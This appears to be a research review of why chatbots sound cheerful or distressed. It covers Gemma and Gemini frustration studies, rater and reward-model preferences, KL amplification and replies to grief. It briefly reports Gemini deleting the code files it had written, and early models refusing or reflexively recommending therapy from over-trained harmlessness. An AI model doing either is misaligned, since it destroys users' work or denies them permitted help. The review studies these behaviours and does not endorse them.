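Anthropic suggests that training pushed Claude away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility. That is plausible, but the researchers compared only the base model with the finished one, so they can't attribute the shift to supervised fine-tuning, preference training or any other step. They studied one Anthropic model, and the company has since released several newer ones. The replies they printed come from prompts where the readings changed a lot. The study doesn't include tone scores for all the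 replies, so it is better evidence about the model's internal activity than about what users read.

### Gemini's self-reproach

In Gemini, Google's commercial chatbot, the unpleasant emotion was easy to see. From June to early August 2025, users posted Gemini replies full of self-reproach, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. In one screenshot, described in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, Gemini called itself a fool that could no longer be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes a case in which Gemini began a coding task hopefully, failed several times and ended by writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

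The screenshots come from users, but Google confirmed the underlying fault. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager there, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica (*Google Gemini struggles to write code*) that it affected less than 1 per cent of Gemini traffic and that updates had already fixed part of the problem. A loop explains why Gemini wrote the same phrase 86 times, but not why that phrase expressed self-reproach, since a model could equally get stuck on "Let me try again".

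### Provoking distress on purpose

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tried to reproduce this behaviour under controlled conditions. They gave nine models from seven families a task and then rejected every answer for three to eight turns. Some tasks were impossible number puzzles. In one, the model had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without reaching 150 as an intermediate result, and was falsely told that a valid solution existed. Other conversations began with easy questions, such as the capital of France, or with real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most of the rejections were flat ("Still wrong. Think harder."), but some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic.

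The researchers collected 4,000 replies per model. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative statement in each reply and scored it from 0 to 10, where 1 or 2 is a mild apology, 5 or more is high frustration, and 9 or 10 is a breakdown. Repeated attempts alone did not count as emotion. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, rescored 260 replies, and 78 per cent of its scores were within one point of Claude's. Some scores were still odd, such as the 5 given to an OLMo reply about fonts, apparently because it contained the phrase "unbearable text mode".

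By the eighth turn, more than 70 per cent of replies from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed high frustration, compared with less than 1 per cent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's mean frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In its worst reply, it wrote that it was giving up, broke down into garbled capitals and ended with 32 crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed coherent but wrote grovelling apologies for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve the puzzle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no more frustration than an occasional "ugh" or "argh", and GPT-5.2 and OLMo used almost only technical language.

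A small Microsoft model, Phi-4 Multimodal, also produced frustrated replies. In an earlier, less formal test, 20 per cent of its replies showed high frustration by the fifth turn, compared with 34 per cent for Google's Gemma.

Two further tests help explain the escalation. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Okay" or "Continue", Gemma's mean score on the impossible puzzles stayed flat at about 1.7, so being stuck was not enough to cause the escalation without the user's criticism. When they kept the criticism but hid Gemma's earlier replies from it, the score rose only to 3.4. Gemma's own miserable replies seem to have led it to write more of the same. This makes sense because the model originally learned to continue documents, and a transcript in which one speaker is increasingly distressed usually continues that way.

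### Base and post-trained models under the same pressure

To find out where the distress came from, Soligo and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They took 20 highly frustrated replies from post-trained Gemma and cut them short. Some cuts came 20 tokens into the reply, to test whether a model would introduce frustration by itself. Others came where the first emotional words appeared, to test whether it would continue it. Claude reworded each opening to sound less like Gemma, and each of the six models wrote 50 continuations per opening.

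On the number puzzles, the base models scored similarly, with no mean above 1.5. On the ordinary questions, where every opening stopped at the first emotional words, base OLMo showed high frustration most often, in 14 per cent of its continuations, compared with 8 per cent for base Gemma and 5 per cent for base Qwen.

The model families then diverged in post-training, which reduced frustration in OLMo and Qwen but increased it in Gemma. Post-trained Gemma became highly frustrated in 6 per cent of continuations from the early cuts, compared with 2 per cent for base Gemma, while post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. Base OLMo had been the most distressed base model on ordinary questions, but after post-training it hardly expressed emotion under pressure. Post-training had similarly made its fiction less emotional.

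The comparison may exaggerate Gemma's problem somewhat. Claude reworded only the final reply, so the earlier turns were still in Gemma's own words, and post-trained Gemma may be more likely to continue in its own style. The 6 and 2 per cent figures also represent only roughly 30 and 10 replies, all based on the same ten puzzle conversations. But Qwen and OLMo moved in the opposite direction, so it is hard to argue that post-training always has the same effect.

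The researchers had no intermediate versions of Gemma and no details of its post-training, so they couldn't identify the cause. A commenter on *Gemma needs help*, the researchers' summary of their work, wondered whether a model trained very hard to please might "crash out" when it can't deliver. That would fit the grovelling apologies and would mean that the despair and the familiar eagerness have the same source, but the researchers didn't test it.

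### Training the distress away

The researchers reassured Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible would also count as success. Its mean frustration score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of replies still showed high frustration. The researchers then kept the calmest of these replies, removed the reassurance from the prompts and used the edited conversations as training data.

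The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies mixed with 500 ordinary examples, but this did not reduce the distress. One variant, trained on replies in the voice of an enthusiastic teacher, made it slightly worse. Its answers also became much longer, averaging 1,074 words in one test compared with 447 originally, and the researchers suspect that the extra length left more room for emotion.

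DPO worked far better. Each training pair contained a calm reply and a frustrated one to the same puzzle, so the model learned what to avoid as well as what to imitate. After one pass through 280 pairs, the average share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. It also fell on easy questions and WildChat prompts, although all the pairs were about number puzzles. Gemma's scores on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding did not drop.

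The change seems to go deeper than word choice. Adjusting only layers 30 to 35 of the model's 62 worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them, while adjusting only the layers from 40 onwards, closer to the output, did little. Internal readings of anger and sadness also fell. But when the researchers started the retrained model near the end of an extremely distressed reply, 38 per cent of its continuations remained highly frustrated, about the same share as for the base model.

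The judge looked only for negative emotion, so a reply could score low on this scale and still have the wrong tone. One of the "calm" replies in the training data, written to a user who had just rejected an answer, called double-checking "the heart of good problem-solving!" After training, Gemma responded to another string of rejections with "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" Such replies are more pleasant to read than a breakdown, but they sound a lot like the chirpy chatbot people complain about. Soligo and colleagues doubt that the goal should be almost no negative emotion, and would rather developers shaped a stable tone during the original post-training.

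Google may have done something similar. In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4. Its frustration still rose from turn to turn and was slightly worse than other models', but it was far below Gemma 3's. They also rewrote Gemma 4's first six replies to sound more frustrated. Its frustration dropped sharply in the next replies, whereas Gemma 3 had kept the frustrated tone after the same change. The write-up is informal, and Dhoot and Shah don't know what Google changed.

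### Is "uniformly" the right word?

The evidence is against chatbots being "uniformly upbeat" in the sense that all of them are upbeat. Post-training lowered the readings for cheerfulness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made Gemma 3 more prone to despair and made OLMo and Qwen less so. Reducing despair doesn't necessarily add cheer, as OLMo's dry technical replies show. The effect varies by developer and model generation. Neither study separates harmlessness training from the rest of post-training.

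"Uniformly upbeat" could also mean that a given chatbot is upbeat whatever the situation. Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 are clear exceptions, since both could go from calm to abject apology within one conversation. That emotional range was too wide for a puzzle or a coding problem.

Few users would have seen this, though. Gemma's distress appeared only after several rejections in a row, and Google said Gemini's looping affected under 1 per cent of traffic. Someone who had only short conversations could have found the chatbot cheerful every time. The evidence therefore shows that chatbots are not uniformly upbeat, but many may still be too cheerful by default when a conversation is going well.

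## Which part of training sets an assistant's tone?

An assistant's default cheerfulness could come from its harmlessness data, its helpfulness data, the tastes of the raters who compare its answers, or the character its developer chooses. The evidence is strongest for raters' tastes. Researchers have measured a mild preference for upbeat answers, and preference training can mathematically amplify a mild preference until it dominates. Harmlessness data seem more likely to make a model cautious and repetitive than cheerful.

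### Harmlessness data

Early in their work on Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated responses to every remotely sensitive question. For example, the models recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

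Bai and colleagues blamed their method of collecting data. Because crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, the models learned what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. A model could score very well by writing "I can't answer that", which is easy to learn and hard to improve on. They wanted a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", which would explain what is wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

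The conflict between the two aims also appeared in their reward models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness judgements, and vice versa. This makes sense, since people often judge a refusal to be more harmless but less helpful than the alternative. Larger reward models handled the conflict better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in the smallest model and 1.5 per cent in the largest.

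The final assistant still avoided some questions. It apologised when asked who the most beautiful person is, and said it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on beauty. But it gave a full and respectful answer when asked whether people with mental illness are crazy. Bai and colleagues found that changing the balance between the two aims could make a model extremely avoidant or almost always willing to engage.

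None of this sounds chirpy. A model that refers every unhappy user to a therapist has a narrow emotional range, and its tone will often be wrong for someone who is merely annoyed. But the fault is that the model sounds impersonal, which can happen without training it to be more cheerful.

Harmlessness data might still affect tone indirectly, by leading a reward model to give certain words low scores. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one small model, "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" were near the top, while "killers", "massacres" and the harmless word "pathologist" were near the bottom. The reward models also gave low scores to words for some groups of people, including "homosexuals"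 and "Jews". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be an unintended result of harmlessness training.

One possible explanation is that such words often appear in abusive messages, so a reward model learns to penalise the words along with the abuse. If the same thing happened with words about death or illness, an assistant might learn to avoid discussing a bereaved user's loss. This is speculation, and the test used single words, so we can infer little from it about how a reward model would score a whole letter of condolence.

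No published experiment seems to vary harmlessness data alone and measure tone. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data, but they measured only how well those models predicted people's choices. *AgentAlign* (2025) offers a more suitable comparison between two versions of a small Qwen model, one trained with examples of harmful requests and one without. The version trained without them lost most of its ability to recognise and refuse such requests, but the study scored only refusals and task performance, not tone.

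### Helpfulness data

Two of the sample replies that Bai and colleagues printed end with "Hope this helps!" One corrects the spelling in a paragraph about shopping, and the other is about a software fault. A professional writer who answered the spelling request for comparison added no such ending. The model had been trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but judgements about harm have little to do with spelling, so the helpfulness data are the more likely source of the friendly sign-off.

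However, helpfulness data is difficult to separate from raters' taste. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, though it told them that lying wasn't helpful. At one stage, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80 per cent of the data. If those people liked friendly sign-offs, the model would have learned to treat them as helpful.

Asking raters more specific questions may reduce this effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared several collections of preference data in *From Lists to Emojis* and found weaker stylistic biases in UltraFeedback. For that collection, GPT-4 scored each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, whereas the other collections recorded a general preference. They think the separate scores may explain the difference. If so, some of the cheer that people attribute to helpfulness training comes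 from asking raters for a general preference instead of scores on specific qualities.

### What Arena's voters prefer

Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public ranking that developers care about. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) introduced "Sentiment Control", a version of the ranking that tries to remove the advantage a model gets from its style and tone.

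The method starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score and predicts the winner from the difference between two scores. Sentiment Control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + Σ w_k · (difference in feature k)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, and w_k is the weight of a feature such as length. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values, estimates the strengths and weights together. A positive weight means answers with more of the feature tend to win, after allowing for which chatbots wrote them.

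Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, sorted the tone of each chatbot's responses into five classes. Its instructions were to judge only the chatbot's own expression, ignoring the user's messages and how happy or sad the subject was. "Positive" meant friendly and supportive, while "very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and very cheerful. These are the weights from the full analysis and from a second analysis that left out length and formatting.

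| Feature | Full analysis | Emoji and sentiment only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Voters favoured positive answers over neutral ones, and very positive answers most of all. Length had about eight times the weight of a very positive tone, so cheerfulness was far from the main influence on votes. Emojis counted slightly against an answer. Chen and colleagues don't give the scale of each feature, so the weights can't be converted directly into chances of winning.

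Chen and colleagues report that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and merely positive ones 55 per cent of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time. They suggest that these cases include requests such as "Roast me", where a chatbot that obliges does better than one that declines to be rude. If they are right, the votes reflect a preference for the requested tone as well as a preference for cheer.

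After the adjustment, xAI's Grok-3 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose. The adjustment covered length and formatting as well as sentiment, so these changes don't show how many places a model gained from cheerfulness alone.

Chen and colleagues also warn that the analysis is observational. Cheerful answers may be better in ways the regression doesn't capture. The analysis also pools all kinds of prompts, and a preference for enthusiasm in answers about holidays or code may not carry over to messages about a death.

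### What reward models learn from raters

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They removed a particular feature from answers that contained it and asked different judges to choose between the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with exclamation marks 80.5 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Of the six open models they tested, three also preferred exclamation marks, at rates between 64 and 78 per cent, while the other three chose the version with them only 28 to 38 per cent of the time.

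In the existing preference data, both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Only GPT-4 favoured emojis, which is consistent with their slightly negative weight in the Arena votes. An assistant that uses many emojis may therefore have learned to do so from an AI judge.

Researchers are still trying to remove these biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks among the features that can mislead a reward model, and *BiasReducer* (2026) covers biases involving emojis, exclamation marks and sentiment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares preference models' choices with people's on pairs of answers that isolate one superficial feature. The models relied too much on such features, which the paper traces to imbalances between the chosen and rejected answers in the training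 data. A reward model can thus turn a weak pattern in people's choices into a stronger preference than people have.

Reward models may also favour text that sounds like a familiar chatbot. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines whether their scores vary with how typical an answer is of a particular model. It notes that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are heavily represented in public preference data, so reward models may learn to recognise their styles. If those older assistants were cheerful, newer ones could inherit the cheer without any rater asking for it, though the study doesn't test this.

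There is evidence that raters' original preference for cheerful answers is weak. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that, in its data, chosen answers contained slightly more joy and love than rejected ones, and slightly less anger. But sentiment alone was almost useless for predicting which answer was chosen, and refusals did not distinguish the two groups well either. If most preference data look like this, something would have to amplify the raters' preference to make an assistant strongly cheerful by default.

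### How a small preference grows

Preference training can do this because of how it balances reward against staying close to the reference model. Write β for the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty (the λ in the earlier formula). For one prompt, training chooses the probabilities π(y) of the possible answers so as to maximise

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. The probabilities must sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, which requires r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

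π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β). When β is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in this multiplier.

Suppose that 20 per cent of the reference model's answers to a prompt are upbeat, and that the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than other answers of the same quality. With β = 0.1, the odds of an upbeat answer rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148, from 0.25 to about 37. The share of upbeat answers therefore rises from 20 to about 97 per cent.

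These numbers are illustrative but not extreme. In a Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.5 means that raters choose the upbeat answer about 62 per cent of the time. On Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones at a similar rate, 64 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their DPO experiments. The table shows how the final share of upbeat answers depends on β when the starting share is again 20 per cent.

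| β | Raters choose the upbeat answer 52% of the time (bonus 0.1) | Raters choose it 62% of the time (bonus 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 65% | More than 99.9% |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that if raters favour answers that agree with users on average, the learned reward does too, and optimisation then amplifies that preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form "preference collapse" and trace it to the KL penalty itself. In the example, raters chose the less upbeat answer 38 per cent of the time, but the trained model would give it only 3 per cent of the time.

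This narrowing can happen even when training works as intended. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* explains that the reward, the reference model and the type and strength of the penalty determine the mix of answers that training aims for. When the penalty is weak, that mix tends to have little variety. A standard reward model also scores each answer separately, so using the same tone in every conversation does not lower a model's score.

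Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the growth in practice with bold text and lists. They started with 71,600 comparisons, after removing every answer that contained the feature being tested. A reward model trained on these comparisons scored bold text higher 57.5 per cent of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons that favoured bold text, equal to 0.7 per cent of the data, raised this to 88 per cent. Adding the same proportion of comparisons that favoured lists raised the figure for lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent.

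They then used biased reward models to train assistants, which went on to use more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the assistant kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content. Adding an exclamation mark is just as easy, so tone could plausibly spread the same way, but they didn't test this.

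### What limits the growth

Developers stop training long before a model reaches the mix that the formula describes. Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001. At that weight, the formula would multiply the odds in the example by a number with more than 200 digits. They say the penalty probably had little effect during most of the training and might have been unnecessary. The limited amount of training did more than the penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

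The reference model matters as well. If only one answer in a thousand had been upbeat at the start, the same bonus and the same β would have raised the share to about 13 per cent instead of 97. The examples used in supervised fine-tuning can therefore affect the final tone by changing how often the model is upbeat before preference training begins. *Lecture 9*, from the teaching material for Lambert's *RLHF Book*, describes a strong form of this idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment only selects a format and tone. The lecture rejects this as too dismissive of modern post-training, but a model can learn a great deal in post-training and still get its tone there.

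The bonus of 0.5 also depended on the two answers being equally good apart from tone. If enthusiasm replaces useful content, raters may prefer the plainer answer. More importantly, the bonus can change with the situation. Suppose raters dislike an upbeat reply to "My dog died this morning" as much as they like one elsewhere, so the bonus becomes a penalty of 0.5. The formula then reduces the share of upbeat replies from 20 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

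Preference training can therefore make a fitting tone more reliable as easily as it can spread cheerfulness. An assistant would become uniformly upbeat only if the reward model gave the bonus whatever the user had said. Christian and colleagues found that reward models were somewhat sensitive to context even in a one-word test. The models normally distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones, but a negatively framed question reversed the pattern. Preference training also does not always make writing more pleasant, since OLMo's stories mostly became calmer after supervised fine-tuning.

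### The model that wrote about weddings

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, recounts an often-repeated story about what can happen when the reward ignores the situation. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told the writer that researchers there had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever opening they gave it, the model ended up describing a wedding party.

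The transition usually made sense within the story, but in at least one case the model ended the current story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The sentiment scorer probably classified weddings as positive with higher confidence than other happy events, which made a wedding the highest-scoring ending for any story.

The post gives this account as an anecdote, which the writer introduces with "It was something like this". It includes no samples, scores or training details. Christiano said the team had tested only openings from a collection of fiction and that, as far as he knew, OpenAI didn't investigate further. The story is good evidence that someone at OpenAI saw the behaviour, but we can't infer much from it about how often it happens.

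The anecdote is also a poor model of ordinary preference training. A wedding party scores highly in any text if the reward is for positive sentiment, but someone judging helpfulness would reject one in a reply about tax or a broken printer. The anecdote illustrates what the formula predicts when the reward measures only pleasantness and training optimises strongly for it.

The rest of the post needs more caution because it attributes the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to RLHF, and the writer later learned that this model had probably not been trained with RLHF. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, failed to reproduce the results in text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The repetition was more noticeable in text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate examples (supervised fine-tuning). That kind of training can evidently narrow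 a model's answers too, so a narrow emotional range doesn't by itself show that preference training is the cause.

### The developer's choice of character

A developer can also choose an assistant's tone and train for it directly, without relying on what ordinary raters like. Maiya and colleagues showed that the same small models could become caring, sarcastic or poetic, depending on the statements their trainers wrote. Soligo and colleagues needed only 280 pairs of answers to make Gemma 3 calm under criticism.

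Finished products also differ in ways that are hard to explain by a shared human taste. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit for measuring the personality traits that feedback data encourage and that models display. The paper uses it to compare GPT, Gemini and Claude models, and to examine how two versions of Llama 4 Maverick differ in manner despite sharing a name.

Anthropic may have departed from popular taste in training Claude. Arena's voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones, yet Claude 3.7 was among the more subdued models on the site, and post-training lowered the "cheerful" and "enthusiastic" readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic had trained only for what most voters like, its models would probably be more upbeat. Its character training is an obvious possible explanation, but the company hasn't published a comparison of the model with and without it.

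The developer's choice overlaps with the other causes because the developer selects the raters, writes their instructions, decides how much each kind of data counts and chooses when to stop training. It can also set rules for tone, or withdraw a model whose tone goes wrong, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. Much of the cheer may well start with raters' taste, but a developer that notices it can change the reward.

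## Do assistants answer grief and distress too brightly?

A preference for cheerful answers to everyday questions may not extend to grief. In the most direct study of replies to distressed people, the model was rarely blatantly over-optimistic about grief and anxiety. It more often played down the person's trouble, usually with generic advice. Yet people who compare replies without knowing who wrote them tend to find the models' replies more empathic than those written by humans.

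### Labelling the replies

Almajed and ALdayel collected 745 Reddit posts for their 2026 conference paper, *Incongruent Positivity*. They treated the 379 posts from forums about grief and stress as severe concerns, and the 366 from forums about general advice and uncertain romantic relationships as mild ones. For each post, they took the highest-ranked human reply and had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct write another. This Meta chat model has one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

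Two trained annotators labelled each reply. These are the paper's own examples, slightly shortened.

| Label | The user's trouble | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | Overwhelmed by homework | Stop overthinking, take a deep breath and move on |
| Minimising | Burned out and unable to study | Everyone goes through this, so drink more water and walk daily |
| Unrealistic | Has failed a test three times and feels hopeless | Believe in yourself and everything will magically work out |
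| None | Stressed about a job interview | That sounds tough. Is anything specific making it worse? |

Only the "unrealistic" reply is bright. The dismissive one is curt, and the minimising one sounds bored. Almajed and ALdayel group all three as misguided positivity, so their labels also cover replies that brush a person off without any cheer. A high score on these labels therefore indicates a mismatch in tone, but not necessarily too much positivity.

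### What the published figures show

These are the percentages from the paper's main chart.

| Label | Human, mild | Model, mild | Human, severe | Model, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 11.9 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 15.4 |
| Minimising | 56.8 | 19.4 | 26.8 | 33.0 |
| Unrealistic | 20.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| None | 11.2 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 51.0 |

The paper's written summary assigns several of these numbers to the wrong group, as did Almajed and ALdayel's 2025 preprint. The summary states that 64.2 per cent of human replies to mild posts had no fault, although 56.8 per cent of those replies were supposedly minimising. In the chart, the 64.2 per cent belongs to severe posts, and an appendix confirms this. The summary also states that about 0.5 per cent of human replies to severe posts were unrealistic, but the chart shows 2.1 per cent. The chart is more trustworthy because each column adds up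 to about 100 and the significance tests in the appendix fit its numbers.

On severe posts, the model was dismissive about twice as often as the human writers and minimising somewhat more often. Faults made up 49 per cent of the model's labels and 36 per cent of the human writers'. On mild posts, the model did far better than the human writers, with faults making up 24 per cent of its labels and 89 per cent of theirs.

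Annotators found fault with nearly nine in ten of the most popular human replies on advice forums, perhaps because readers there vote for blunt advice, while the annotators were looking for emotional support. If so, the human figures for mild posts mostly reflect what these forums are for. The severe posts offer a fairer comparison, because people on a grief forum are more likely to be looking for comfort.

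The annotators also chose which of the two replies, shown without their sources, gave more emotional relief. The written summary of the results is misleading, because its figures for severe posts add up to only 84 per cent: the model's reply was better for 1.6 per cent and the human's for 50.1 per cent, with 11.2 per cent equal and 21.3 per cent offering no relief. The chart contains two complete sets of numbers, and only one way of assigning them gives whole numbers of posts.

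| More emotional relief from | Mild posts | Severe posts |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 65.8 | 33.8 |
| The human | 1.6 | 50.1 |
| Both equally | 11.2 | 6.3 |
| Neither | 21.3 | 9.8 |

The annotators preferred the human reply for half of the severe posts and the model's reply for a third. They preferred the human reply for 1.6 per cent of the mild posts.

### How much of this survives?

The fault labels for severe posts are not very reliable. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.88 for these labels on mild posts but only 0.31 on severe ones. Almajed and ALdayel attribute the drop to the difficulty of judging replies to serious distress. This is plausible, since one reader could find "time will help" kind and another could find it dismissive. With agreement this low, different annotators might have produced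 noticeably different percentages. Agreement about which reply gave more relief was better, at 0.57.

Almajed and ALdayel tested whether replies differed between mild and severe posts, but not whether the model's replies differed from the humans'. With 379 replies from each, a simple test suggests that chance alone would rarely produce the gap in dismissive replies. The gap in minimising replies is less certain (p ≈ 0.06).

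The division into mild and severe is also rough, because it depends on the forum rather than the post's content. A post about annoying homework counts as severe in the stress forum, and one about a collapsing marriage counts as mild in a general advice forum.

The best-supported result is that this small model brushed off people with severe concerns more often than the top-ranked human replies did. Annotators also chose the human reply as the more comforting one more often, though by no means always. The model's 0.5 per cent amounts to about two replies, too few to support the paper's broader claim that language models are prone to unrealistic positivity about serious distress. Results from one model with a billion parameters are also weak evidence about the far larger models behind ChatGPT or Claude.

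Annotators also labelled how each reply reframed the user's problem, if it did, and these labels support the same reading. On severe posts, about 12 per cent of the labels were "optimism" for both human and model replies. Telling users that their trouble would pass accounted for over half of the model's labels on mild posts, but only about 1 per cent on severe posts. The model was evidently adjusting to something about the situation.

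The largest difference on severe posts was in "relatability", where the writer describes a similar experience. This made up about a third of the human labels and almost none of the model's. A commenter on a grief forum can write that they lost their mother too, which many readers would find more comforting than advice, but a model can't honestly say this.

### Does training on emotional replies help?

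Almajed and ALdayel also tested whether training on more emotional examples would improve a model. They used an existing collection of mental-health support messages in which each reply had a rating for how much emotion it expressed. They drew two sets of 1,047 examples, one with replies that expressed little or no emotion and one with replies that expressed moderate or strong emotion. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on each set.

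Training on the strongly emotional replies produced more minimising than training on the weakly emotional ones. For Llama on severe posts, 53.4 per cent of the labels were for minimising after the strongly emotional training. After the weakly emotional training, 54.2 per cent were "none", so at most 46 per cent could be for minimising. The gap was wider for Mistral on mild posts, at 62.1 per cent compared with at most 42 per cent.

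Almajed and ALdayel suggest that emotionally intense examples teach a model to offer general affirmations and superficial reassurance. This is plausible, because "You're so strong, you'll get through this" is emotional but could fit almost any post. The same training might make a model sound warmer while making its replies less specific.

But a classifier labelled these replies, rather than a person, and it was very poor at recognising minimising. When the researchers tested it on replies that human annotators had already labelled, it wrongly flagged 89 per cent of those that were not minimising. It also missed 60 per cent of the dismissive ones, so the low rate of dismissiveness it found after both kinds of training means little. The classifier may have associated emotional wording with minimising, in which case the results reflect the classifier more than the training.

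The paper gives no scores for the two models before this fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether either set of examples improved them. The fine-tuning also wasn't safety training, since the sets differed in how much emotion the replies expressed, not in how they handled harmful requests. The other studies of replies to distressed people compare finished models with humans. None compares a model before and after safety training, so they can't show whether it caused any of the faults.

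### Blind comparisons favour the models

Most research on this subject asks people to rate replies for empathy without telling them who wrote each one. Models' replies usually score higher than people's. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which all 19 measured effects favoured the models and another in which 13 of 15 studies did.

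Their own results fit the pattern. They took 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel, and mental health. They paid 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field to answer as a close friend would, and had three models answer the same posts. Five hundred other people rated the replies on a five-point scale. The human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, and the models' between 4.14 and 4.20. The models' replies were also rated more appropriate.

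Chatbot replies can still be rated as more compassionate when the human writers are more experienced. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared replies to ten short first-person accounts in four experiments with 556 participants. The first two experiments compared GPT-4's replies with those of five crowdworkers, whom the researchers' team had chosen from a group of ten for their compassionate writing. The other two used replies from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments, even when they knew which replies came from a machine.

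These comparisons have weaknesses. Half of the ten accounts described happy events, which suit a bright reply, and the main scores average over both kinds. The raters were also reading about someone else's life. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a meta-analysis, notes that most of its studies measured empathy with a single question and that the raters included medical students and people standing in for patients. Every comparison used text, which leaves out most of what a doctor or nurse does to comfort someone.

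People may judge a reply differently when it answers something that happened to them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience, good or bad, from the past month. Participants chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, but the researchers then assigned them to one or the other at random for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and participants knew whether they were chatting with an AI or a human.

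Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated its empathy about 0.7 points higher than those who got a human rated their partner's. People who had wanted a human but got the AI rated its empathy no higher than people rated the human partners'. A language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathic in both groups, so the difference apparently came from people's preferences rather than the replies.

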